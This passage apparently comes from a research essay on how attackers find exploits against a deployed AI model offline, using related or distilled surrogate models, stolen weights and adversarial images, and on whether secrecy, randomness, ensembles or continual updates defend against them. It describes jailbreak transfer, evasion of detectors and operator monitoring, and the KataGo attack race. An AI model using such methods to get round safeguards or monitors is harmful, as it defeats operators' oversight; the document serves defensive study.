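The evidence is clearest for rehearsing on a model that shares ancestry with the target. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used the gradient method GCG to find jailbreaks on several public models, then tried them on models made by further training the public ones, five for each. Jailbreaks from a model's own ancestor consistently worked much better than jailbreaks from unrelated models. Tan and colleagues could also predict which jailbreaks would carry over from the ancestor's internal representations alone, and they used those predictions to steer the search. The attacker in their set-up never queries the live model.

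Ancestry may not be a separate cause, since a descendant keeps much of its ancestor's data, features and behaviour. But an attacker can act on it most easily, by finding out which public model a company started from.

### Training a surrogate on the defender's answers

An attacker who lacks a model closely related to the defender can make one by *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller and cheaper models.

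Angell and colleagues tested distillation as preparation for an attack, using three pairs of open models. In each pair, the teacher and student came from different families. They sent the teacher only harmless instructions, 52,000 in all, and trained the student on its answers. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that the student would keep its safety training.

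The student became more like the teacher each time. In one pair, the overlap measure rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. After distillation, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student succeeded more often on the teacher than before. This held in all three pairs, both for ready-made jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the student.

An operator would struggle to spot this preparation. An attacker who spread the 52,000 instructions over 100 accounts would send 520 from each, and a monitor that looks for harmful requests or runs of near-identical queries would find neither. However, the experiment was small, and its largest teacher had 27 billion weights. Distillation between models of the same family also barely changed their similarity, so there may be a limit to how closely a student can match its teacher.

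Companies already distil commercial models on a much larger scale. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies doing this to American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six of them in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

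The agencies describe resellers who hide where requests come from, premium subscriptions shared by whole teams, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They advise American companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, share information with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can send suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

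Altered answers should also help against exploit search, since a student trained on them will resemble the live defender less. But the agencies report that the distilling companies already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures. And if an operator suspects the wrong account, an innocent customer gets worse answers.

### Do weaknesses come with the abilities?

The advisory concerns abilities such as reasoning and coding, but an attacker looking for exploits needs a surrogate that fails on the same inputs as the defender, even if it is much less capable. A student could learn to program as well as its teacher without learning the teacher's responses to strange or hostile text, because ordinary training questions seldom contain such text. A student may also learn from several teachers. The agencies say Moonshot drew on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

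There is early evidence that students do inherit weaknesses. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, wanted to help owners recognise stolen image classifiers. They trained some models on the owner's model's answers and others on the correct answers, then searched for altered images that would fool the first group but not the second. They scored each image by

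*T*(students) × (1 − *T*(independent models)),

where *T* is the share of a group that gives the chosen wrong answer. On a set of small colour images, the best-scoring ones separated students trained on the owner's answers from independent models perfectly. A student evidently picks up some mistakes that are peculiar to its teacher.

Lukas and colleagues searched specifically for such images, so their result does not show what share of all exploits a student inherits. A thief could also keep the student from inheriting the telltale mistakes by training it from scratch with adversarial training.

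In two other experiments, researchers planted the weakness in the teacher before distillation. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small text model trained to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students became more likely to do the same, and the effect grew as their training gave more weight to the teacher's outputs. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), the teacher had a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. The trigger also worked on students, even when they learned from types of data that the attacker had not planned for. But the researchers designed that trigger to survive distillation, which is not true of an accidental weakness.

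Angell and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant, because it used ordinary jailbreaks and tested them in the direction an attacker needs, from student to teacher. Training on harmless answers alone made the student similar enough to the teacher for attacks to transfer better. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a leading commercial model. If the effect holds at that scale, some attackers won't need to distil a model themselves, because DeepSeek has released the weights of R1 and V3, which the agencies say it trained partly on American models' answers.

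### Recovering weights through the interface

An attacker can also try to calculate some of the weights from the defender's outputs, as Nicholas Carlini and a dozen colleagues did in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce a score for every token. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h* is only a few thousand. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then recover *W* up to an unknown invertible matrix like the *Q* above.

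The interfaces did not show every score, but customers could work out the missing ones by raising the chance of chosen tokens and seeing which tokens were most likely. For less than $20, the team recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block or limit the attack.

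The recovered layer is of little use for finding exploits. The attacker cannot calculate gradients without the earlier layers, which contain non-linear steps that this algebra cannot undo. Like Proof Pudding, the case is mainly a reason to withhold numerical scores from users. Withholding them won't prevent distillation, since Angell and colleagues' student models learned from text alone.

### Carry-over to commercial models

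The highest recent carry-over rates to commercial models come from attacks on how those models read images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. The attack changes each colour value in the first picture by at most 16 on a scale of 255, until five open models represent it much as they represent the second. Three of the five are versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and the other two are DINOv2 and the small InternVL3-1B.

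They then asked a commercial model for a short description of the altered picture. Another model compared this description with the commercial model's description of the second picture, and a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model.

| Commercial model | Best earlier method tested | Jia and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 67% |
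| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 25–32% | 56–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71% | 81% |

*Share of altered pictures that misled each commercial model. All the attacks in the right-hand column came from the same five open models.*

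Newer models were not reliably harder to fool. Wang, Ma and colleagues tried a similar attack with the same five surrogates in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026). The success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, but rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Cleaning a picture before the model reads it gives some protection. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, the most effective of six cleaning methods cut the average success rate from 86% to 59%.

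A wrong description is a serious failure for a defender that checks faces or reads documents, but a much smaller one than breaking a rule. Gupta and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which pictures designed to jailbreak one open model failed to jailbreak others. They suggest that a picture affects the language part of such a model much as a direct change to its internal numbers would, so it carries over only when the models' representations line up. Commercial developers may use image-reading components similar to the open ones, which would explain the high rates in the table, but they do not publish those details.

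Results for text vary more. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models that read both images and text, optimised jailbreak text on two at a time, and tried it on the other 14. A single attack could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Attacks tended to work better on models built from the same language model as the two used to optimise them.

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on language models that rank products for shoppers. The attacker adds a short, natural-sounding passage to one product's description to move it up the list. Passages optimised on Llama-3.1-8B gave the promoted cameras an average position of 3.37 on that model. The same passages gave averages of 3.49 on Mistral-7B, 3.92 on DeepSeek-7B and 3.32 on Vicuna-7B, so almost all of the effect carried over to other small open models.

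On GPT-5.1, the average position was 5.76. Xing and colleagues call this partial effectiveness because an older method did slightly worse, at 5.95. But they expect an average of 5.5 with no attack, so there is no clear sign that either method moved the products up. GPT-5.1 might have ranked these cameras lower without the added text, so a small effect is possible, but the comparison does not include that baseline.

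### How much protection secrecy gives

If the image results are treated as rough carry-over rates, keeping the weights secret lowers the rate from nearly 100% to between 56% and 82%. Under the earlier formula, an attacker facing operators who catch half of all failed attempts would then have a 72% to 90% chance of succeeding before being caught. For the product rankings on GPT-5.1, the rate was close to zero, and searching on Llama gained the attacker almost nothing.

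Those chances are overestimates if exploits from one surrogate tend to work or fail together on a particular defender. Using several surrogates should reduce the risk that all the exploits fail, if the surrogates differ enough. Gupta and colleagues found that optimising pictures against up to seven classifiers worked no better than using one, but their classifiers all had the same design and training data.

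Keeping weights secret therefore protects some defenders much more than others. A company that fine-tunes a public model and hides only the final weights probably gains little. If a model was trained independently, few people can query it, and it returns no scores, an attacker has poorer surrogates and less material for improving them. The attacker can still use search tools developed on unrelated models, such as the *Claudini* algorithms, but can run them only on those surrogates.

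Owners can estimate how much protection they get from keeping the weights secret by attacking public models and distilled students of their own defender, then privately testing the resulting exploits on the defender. The share that works is an estimate of the carry-over rate an outsider could achieve with the same surrogates. An attacker who builds a better surrogate will achieve a higher rate.

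## Can randomness make offline results unreliable?

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. One wins if the coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose one player follows a program that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. An opponent with a copy of the program can run it before each round, see what it will choose and win every time. The player can prevent this by tossing the coin and showing whatever comes up. Even an opponent who knows everything about the player, including the plan to toss, will then win only half the rounds on average.

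An attacker with a copy of the defending AI can learn the odds of a random choice but not its outcome. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other's robot. Its example is a robot that plays rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. An opponent who learns these odds gains nothing, but one who can also predict the robot's random numbers wins every game.

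The defender has to make a new random choice for each input. If the owner picks at random among three robots, each with one fixed move, simulating the chosen robot reveals its move. Similarly, an owner who trains several models and deploys one at random gains nothing from the randomness once an attacker has copied that model. The result of each choice also must not depend on anything in the copy. Computers usually calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce them.

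Language models already make random choices. They normally pick each fragment of text at random, using probabilities that depend on the weights. An attacker with a copy can run an exploit a thousand times, count the successes and keep the exploit with the best record. If *S*(*x*, *r*) is 1 when input *x* succeeds under random draw *r* and 0 when it fails, the most the attacker can expect from a single live attempt is

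*c* = max over *x* of E[*S*(*x*, *r*)],

where E is the average over all draws. This is the highest carry-over rate available to an attacker with a perfect copy. Against a deterministic defender with any exploits at all, *c* is 100%. Randomness helps a single-attempt defence only as far as it lowers *c*.

### Drawing a new detector for each input

Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, apply this idea to detectors, programs that flag images altered to fool a classifier. They point out that even a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks is inadequate against an attacker with a copy, because the attacker can generate a few thousand altered images, run them through the copy and send only the few that it missed. Fisher and colleagues propose building a very large family of detectors and drawing one or more at random for each image.

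Fisher and colleagues use detectors called fingerprints, each of which is the average of 50 randomly chosen numbers from the classifier's last layers. An attack that makes the classifier classify a goldfish as a banana may change mainly the numbers that determine its answer, so other numbers may still carry traces of the goldfish. The researchers keep the fingerprints whose values differ clearly between images of real bananas and images altered to pass as bananas.

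With 20 fingerprints per image, the defense detected between 93.6% and 99.9% of attacks on two classifiers, with false alarms on 1% to 5% of unaltered images. But the tests used the 20 fingerprints that had worked best in training, so the results may overstate how well randomly drawn ones would do. The attacks also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the fingerprints could try to make all the numbers in the last layers resemble those of a real banana. If that succeeded, the image would get past every fingerprint.

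The benefit of a random draw depends on how many detectors a single input can evade. Suppose an owner has 100 detectors that each independently miss 10% of attacks. An average attack evades ten detectors, but an attacker who tests a million attacks on a copy will typically find one that evades 26 or 27. If each detector misses only 0.1%, the best of a million attacks will typically evade four.

An input that evades 30 of the 100 detectors gets past a randomly chosen detector 30% of the time. If failure carries no penalty, the attacker can keep sending the same input, and the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

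An owner who can run all 100 detectors on every input can instead take a majority vote, which would always catch the input that evades 30. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a more general result of this kind for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. The owner can draw several sets of noise in advance and take the majority answer, which keeps the original classifier's performance without any randomness during use.

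| Detectors that the attacker's best input evades | Random draw, one attempt | Random draw, five unpunished attempts | Majority vote of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| 30 | 30% | 83% | 0% |
| 60 | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 90 | 90% | over 99.9% | 100% |

*Chance that the attacker succeeds, in the illustration with 100 detectors.*

An owner with 100 detectors can take a majority vote or run one detector chosen at random. The vote is better if no input evades half the detectors. If some input evades more than half, an attacker with a copy can find it and beat the vote every time, so the random choice is better. The random choice also takes less computing, because the owner runs only one detector.

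### Attacks that work on average

An attacker who can't predict the draw can still search for an input that works under most draws. The attacker looks for a change δ to the input that makes the classifier's average loss over all draws *r* as large as possible, rather than its loss on one draw:

E[ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ; *r*), *y*)].

To find an input that works despite the randomness, the attacker runs the copy under many random draws, averages the gradients and changes the input in the direction that does the most damage on average. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called *expectation over transformation*, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) to make images and objects that keep fooling a classifier when seen from different angles. Attackers used a similar approach to overcome a defence that randomly resized images, by applying the same transformations during their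 search.

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) tested three defences that randomly alter images before classification. Randomness could help against attackers who knew nothing about the defence, but attackers who knew the whole system and averaged over its randomness defeated all three. More randomness meant that these attacks needed more steps or larger changes to the image. Extra steps on a private copy take only computing time, although a guard might notice a larger change.

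Randomness can do more against an attacker who has no copy. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, added random noise to the probabilities that a classifier returns. One of the attacks they tested estimates each slope by sending two almost identical images and dividing the difference in results by the distance between the images. That distance was 0.0002, so dividing by it multiplies any error by 5,000. The noise could cut this attack's success rate to 0%. An attacker with the weights can leave the noise out, because the defence adds it after the model finishes its calculation.

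Goodfellow points out that any fixed random model will be wrong at least half the time on an input whose correct answer is not the model's most probable one, and that an attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly. With a copy, the attacker can estimate the error rate for each candidate input in advance instead of sending it many times to the live system.

Attackers who want one particular wrong answer can't count on succeeding even half the time. If a model chooses among ten answers, the most probable one might have a probability of only a little over 10%. Even a 50% chance of a break-in would be a great improvement for Goodfellow's guarded building, where an intruder with a copy of the AI would otherwise be nearly certain to get in. The same rate would do little to protect a spam filter, because a spammer can send the same message thousands of times.

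### Repeated attempts

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible. They call one of their reasons the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

Suppose a classifier draws new randomness for every query and labels a certain input correctly with probability *p*. If an attacker sends the input *N* times, the chance that the classifier is right every time is *p*^*N*. If the owner instead draws the randomness once and keeps it, the classifier is right on every query with probability *p* and wrong on every query otherwise. Since *p*^*N* is never greater than *p*, an attacker who can retry is at least as likely to succeed against the classifier that redraws its randomness. With *p* = 0.99 and 100 attempts,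 that classifier makes no mistakes 37% of the time, compared with 99% for the fixed one.

This proof assumes that the attacker chose the input without knowing the fixed draw. An attacker whose copy includes the draw can search for an input that the fixed classifier always gets wrong. The proof is therefore an argument against randomness when the attacker can keep trying, but it does not show that fixed noise is safer against an attacker who has a copy and only one attempt.

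Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three published defences got their strength from randomness. In *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. The other two defences add noise to an image, then try to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. One does this with a model that scores how natural an image looks. The other, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators.

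The researchers made a version of each defence that reused the same noise for every query, then attacked both this and the random version using gradients. The two versions of smoothing were about equally robust once they used around five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original work. For the defence with the naturalness score, the results were almost identical.

Randomness mattered more for DiffPure. The original version classified 88% of attacked images correctly. With one fixed noise pattern the figure fell to 67%, so about three-quarters of the defence's measured strength remained without any randomness. The figure was 83% when the program alternated between two patterns, and with three it matched the original. The alternating versions are harder to interpret, because an attacker who doesn't track which pattern comes next faces some of the same uncertainty as with real randomness.

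All these results depend on the attacks used. Lucas and colleagues note that fixed noise should in theory make smoothing easier to attack, because the attacker can tailor an input to that noise. They found almost no such effect, but a stronger attack might show one.

Randomness also makes it harder for the owner to find flaws. A failed attack may mean that the defender is robust, or only that noise hid the gradients the attack needed. With a deterministic defender, the owner can check by testing a dense grid of small changes to an input and comparing the result with a gradient search. Lucas and colleagues did this for a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. A single gradient search found weaknesses in only 63% of the images known to have them, while the grid found them in 95%. Random answers would complicate that comparison, which matters to an owner who relies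 on finding flaws before an attacker does.

Randomness can also make it harder for outsiders to trust a defender. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' games, an investor can lend $100,000 to a robot's owner. If the robot cooperates, each side earns $20,000, and if it cheats, the investor loses the loan. If inspection shows only the probability that the robot will cooperate, the investor should still lend when that probability is just over 83%, so the owner has no reason to build a more reliable robot. The investor's expected profit is then too small to cover the cost of the inspection, and the only stable outcome is no loan. If the investor could see what the robot would actually do, there would be a stable outcome in which both sides did better.

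### Mixing models that fail differently

The game-theoretic case for randomness is stronger than these experiments suggest. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example that works much like matching pennies. Half the inputs are negative examples at position 0 on a line. The other half are positive examples, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to one unit. One classifier labels everything left of −½ positive, and the other labels everything right of ½ positive.

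The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input. Moving the positive examples to 0 makes both classifiers label them negative. The attacker has to move the negative examples left to fool the first classifier and right to fool the second. If the owner tosses a coin to choose a classifier for each input, the attacker has to guess which way to move a negative example and will be wrong half the time. The error rate under attack falls from 100% to 75%.

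Meunier and colleagues proved more generally that the best mixtures of classifiers can bring the error rate against an attacker who knows the odds as close as the owner likes to the highest rate an attacker could guarantee without seeing the classifier. Against such a mixture, a copy would give almost no advantage over knowing the task and the range of classifiers the owner might use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), which studies a different model of attack, adds that a defender's equilibrium strategy minimises the worst loss an attacker can cause, even if the attacker behaves irrationally.

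The theorem does not guarantee that the remaining error rate will be low or that owners can find the best mixture. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. The mixtures did only a little over 1% better under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training four networks took about 12 times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

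A year earlier, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues had reported a much larger gain in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They proved that a suitable mixture of classifiers can outperform any deterministic classifier if the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. In their experiment, the defender used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. The mixture classified 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

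Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the mixture did worse than the single network under a better attack. They showed that the attack in Pinot and colleagues' test was flawed because it followed the average gradient of the two networks, which can lead to a change that fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack took the networks one at a time and kept a change only if it did not raise the mixture's average accuracy.

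They later worked out exactly when mixing two models helps. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model. Let *u* be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but no single change fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that mixing helps only if

*u* > |*v*₁ − *v*₂|.

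The best mixture then uses each model half the time, and the attacker's success rate is

(*v*₁ + *v*₂ − *u*) / 2.

Suppose an attacker can fool each model on 60% of inputs. If no change fools both, mixing halves the attacker's success rate to 30%, the lowest rate that two equally vulnerable models can achieve. If *u* is only 10%, the rate falls only to 55%. Pinot and colleagues' mixture was unlikely to meet the condition, because an attacker could fool the second network on every input.

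A large *u* is hard to achieve because models share weaknesses. Attackers can rehearse on a surrogate because exploits transfer between models, and for the same reason one exploit can work against several models in a mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own training method produced mixtures about as robust as the best single models and voting ensembles they compared, so its main advantage was that it needed much less computing.

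Pinot and colleagues proved that when attackers are penalized for attacking, an attack designed to work on every classifier can't be as good as one designed for a particular classifier. A defender who chooses between models unpredictably therefore forces the attacker to use a less effective attack. But if the models are very similar, the difference may be too small to matter.

### Guarantees against an attacker who knows everything

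Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker has the weights. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer to a noisy copy of the image. Then no change smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the most common answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

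If colour values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, then *R* is about 1.16. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the attacker could change each one by about 5 on a scale of 255 without changing the most common answer. No exploit exists within that limit, so having a copy doesn't help the attacker find one.

However, the guarantee covers only small changes. Jia and colleagues' attack on commercial models changed colour values by up to 16 on the same scale. Changing every number by 16 would be about three times the guarantee's limit, even on an image this small. The guarantee also doesn't cover an intruder wearing patterned glasses, which can completely change part of the photograph. It has no direct equivalent for a persuasive argument, because the argument doesn't have to resemble any harmless message.

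In practice, a program has to estimate the most common answer from a limited number of noisy copies. If the vote is close, the result can change from one query to the next, so an attacker can still gain by repeating a query. When Lucas and colleagues let an attacker do this, smoothing with new noise was less accurate than smoothing with fixed noise, even with 100 noisy copies per query. However, using fixed noise invalidates the guarantee if the attacker knows the noise.

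Cryptography offers a different kind of protection, based on problems that would take too much computing to solve. Goodfellow suggests that cryptographic signatures on real photographs may prove more useful than detectors of fake ones. A camera would sign each photograph with a secret key, and a program could check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who copied the program could check signatures but, without the secret key, could not feasibly forge them.

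A defender could use signatures in the same way to decide whose orders to accept. An attacker can test an input against all 100 detectors in moments, but has no realistic chance of guessing the owner's secret key, even offline. The owner doesn't need to change the key for each input, because the key is never stored in the defender and so isn't in the copy.

A signature protects only the identity of the sender. An attacker might steal the key or persuade the person who holds it to sign a harmful order. A defender that reads emails or web pages also has to deal with unsigned text, and signatures can't ensure that it judges that text correctly. The mathematics behind a signature may also fail, as the designers of HAWK discovered.

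### Where a private draw helps

How much randomness protects the defender depends largely on how often operators catch failed attempts. If the attacker's best exploit works 30% of the time and operators catch every failure, the attacker has a 30% chance of success, however long the private search. If operators catch only one failure in ten, that chance rises to 81% under the earlier formula. Limiting the number of attempts would lower it again.

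An owner can also use repetition against the attacker by requiring the defender to approve any irreversible action several times, with new randomness each time, before taking it. If the defender considers a request 20 times and must approve it all 20 times, an exploit that works half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts.

Requiring a request to pass all 20 checks is much less effective against a reliable exploit. An exploit that works 99% of the time would pass all 20 checks 82% of the time, as would a legitimate request that the defender approves 99% of the time. An attacker with a copy can keep searching for an exploit that reliable. The 20 runs also use the same model weights, so they may share the same weakness. Using different models would help if they failed on different inputs, but the attacker could try to copy and study those models too.

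Randomness protects a fixed defender most when attackers get few attempts, failure has serious consequences for them, they can't learn the defender's random draws, and no single input works against most of the options it draws from.

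## Can continual updates outrun the search?

Randomness makes the defender's answers vary, but the probabilities behind them stay the same. Goodfellow calls any fixed model, with or without randomness, a "sitting duck" that an attacker can reliably break after finding one weak point. Goodfellow proposes a model that keeps changing while in use.

Developers have good reasons to freeze a model before releasing it. They can test a frozen model thoroughly and expect it to behave the same way after release, but further training sometimes ruins a model. Goodfellow acknowledged in 2019 that nobody could verify in advance that a training method would keep producing reliable updates.

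As a toy example of a changing defence, Goodfellow describes a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer if it sees one again. An attacker who finds a mistake can then use it only once. If the classifier has to answer, it can pick an answer at random, which still makes any particular wrong answer unlikely. The main drawback is that innocent people often send identical inputs. For example, two recipients of the same email might both ask a spam filter to check it.

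An attacker with a copy can get round this by stockpiling exploits. In the earlier example, the classifier was wrong on 2% of inputs and the attacker could send 10,000. By testing about 500,000 ordinary inputs on the copy, the attacker could collect 10,000 different inputs that the live classifier would also get wrong. An attacker who needs only one success doesn't need a stockpile, because the classifier has no memory of an exploit that nobody has sent.

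Goodfellow hopes that a more sophisticated design could succeed in a "white fading to black box" case, where the attacker starts with a full description of the model but unpredictable updates soon make the description out of date. Such a model can't vary much on close cases, because it still has to answer ordinary inputs correctly, and changing too quickly may make it less accurate. Goodfellow therefore doubts that changing the model would be enough by itself, and suggests also letting it refuse close cases and limiting how many queries each user can send.

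### A race between updates and exploits

Suppose an attacker steals a copy of the defender, and the owner then updates the live version *k* times. If each update independently leaves an exploit working with probability *q*, the exploit still works after *k* updates with probability *q*^*k*. With an invented value of 0.6 for *q*, that is 22% after three updates and 0.6% after ten. Using this probability as the carry-over rate in the earlier formula gives the attacker's chance of succeeding before capture.

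| Updates since the theft | Exploit still works (*q* = 0.6) | Attacker succeeds before capture (*q* = 0.6) | Exploit still works (*q* = 0.9) | Attacker succeeds before capture (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 22% | 36% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1% | 35% | 52% |

*Illustrative model in which operators catch half of all failed attempts.*

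Finding more exploits on the old copy doesn't improve these odds, because each new one is tailored to the same outdated model. The attacker can instead look for exploits that are likely to survive updates, by retraining the copy in several ways and keeping only those that work on all the retrained versions. Stealing the defender's latest version would set *k* back to zero. Updates therefore protect the defender only if old exploits stop working faster than the attacker can replace them and the attacker can't get the new version.

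The model also assumes that every exploit is equally likely to fail at each update. Suppose instead that half of them depend on a weakness that no update touches, and that each update disables 80% of the rest. The first update still leaves 60% of exploits working, but after ten updates 50% still work instead of 0.6%.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

The best-documented race of this kind followed the discovery that a weak program could beat KataGo by capturing large rings of its stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries against frozen copies of the repaired programs, so the attackers always had the version they were attacking.

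KataGo's developer had made the first repair in December 2022, when a small fraction of KataGo's practice games against itself, at first 0.08%, began starting from ring positions set up by hand. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a descendant of that adversary for several months, regularly updating its opponent to KataGo's latest network. The descendant won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. A second adversary found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

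In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from an existing adversary and used 293 more days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo. Including the adversary's earlier training, the total was 9%.

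Almost a year of routine training updates had done little to stop the earlier ring adversary. It could beat every KataGo network of the same design released since March 2023, until the developer trained KataGo on positions from the adversary's games.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues started with KataGo's June 2022 network and alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary against the improved defender. Because the training data included games from all the earlier rounds, each new defender could usually beat all the adversaries trained before it if it searched at least 16 positions per move.

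The final defender still lost to new attacks. The ninth adversary, trained with 26% of the defender's training compute, won as many as 90% of games. It won 59% when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made a strong attack harder to find.

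Across the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 processor-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Repairing a known weakness took much less computation than finding the next one. That difference would favour an owner who could watch attackers search and respond to each discovery. But when attackers search in private, the owner has to run a similar search or wait for a live attack.

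The third repair replaced KataGo's type of network. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain their trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After more training against the new program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

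Most of the reliable attacks in the study were variants of the original one, differing in the ring's size and position and in the arrangement of stones inside it. An amateur can defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, but KataGo's networks learned to handle one variant without learning to handle the next. The gift attack shows a similar pattern. Its adversary was much less effective against older KataGo networks because its exact play depended on the version, but the developer found that those networks misjudged the same positions.

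According to KataGo's training website, the project had published 944 networks by mid-2026, an average of about one every two days since November 2020, including larger and stronger ones in March and April 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that KataGo has since released a transformer-based design. Neither announcement mentions testing against ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that a transformer alone would stop them. Anyone can download the new networks, so frequent updates don't leave an attacker with an outdated copy.

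### Moving targets in malware detection

Security engineers call a system that regularly changes its configuration a *moving target defence*. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four such defences for programs that detect malicious software. Each defence had several models and was supposed to switch between them or generate new ones.

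The attackers had no copy of the defence. In one method, they sent it up to about 1,500 sample programs and trained four types of surrogate on its answers. They then altered malicious programs and kept those that fooled at least three of the surrogates. Against the weakest defences, this succeeded up to 96% of the time on two sets of Android programs and 42% on a set of Windows programs. Requiring a program to fool several surrogates worked better than using just one, which suggests that an attacker with an outdated copy could also benefit from testing exploits on several altered versions of it.

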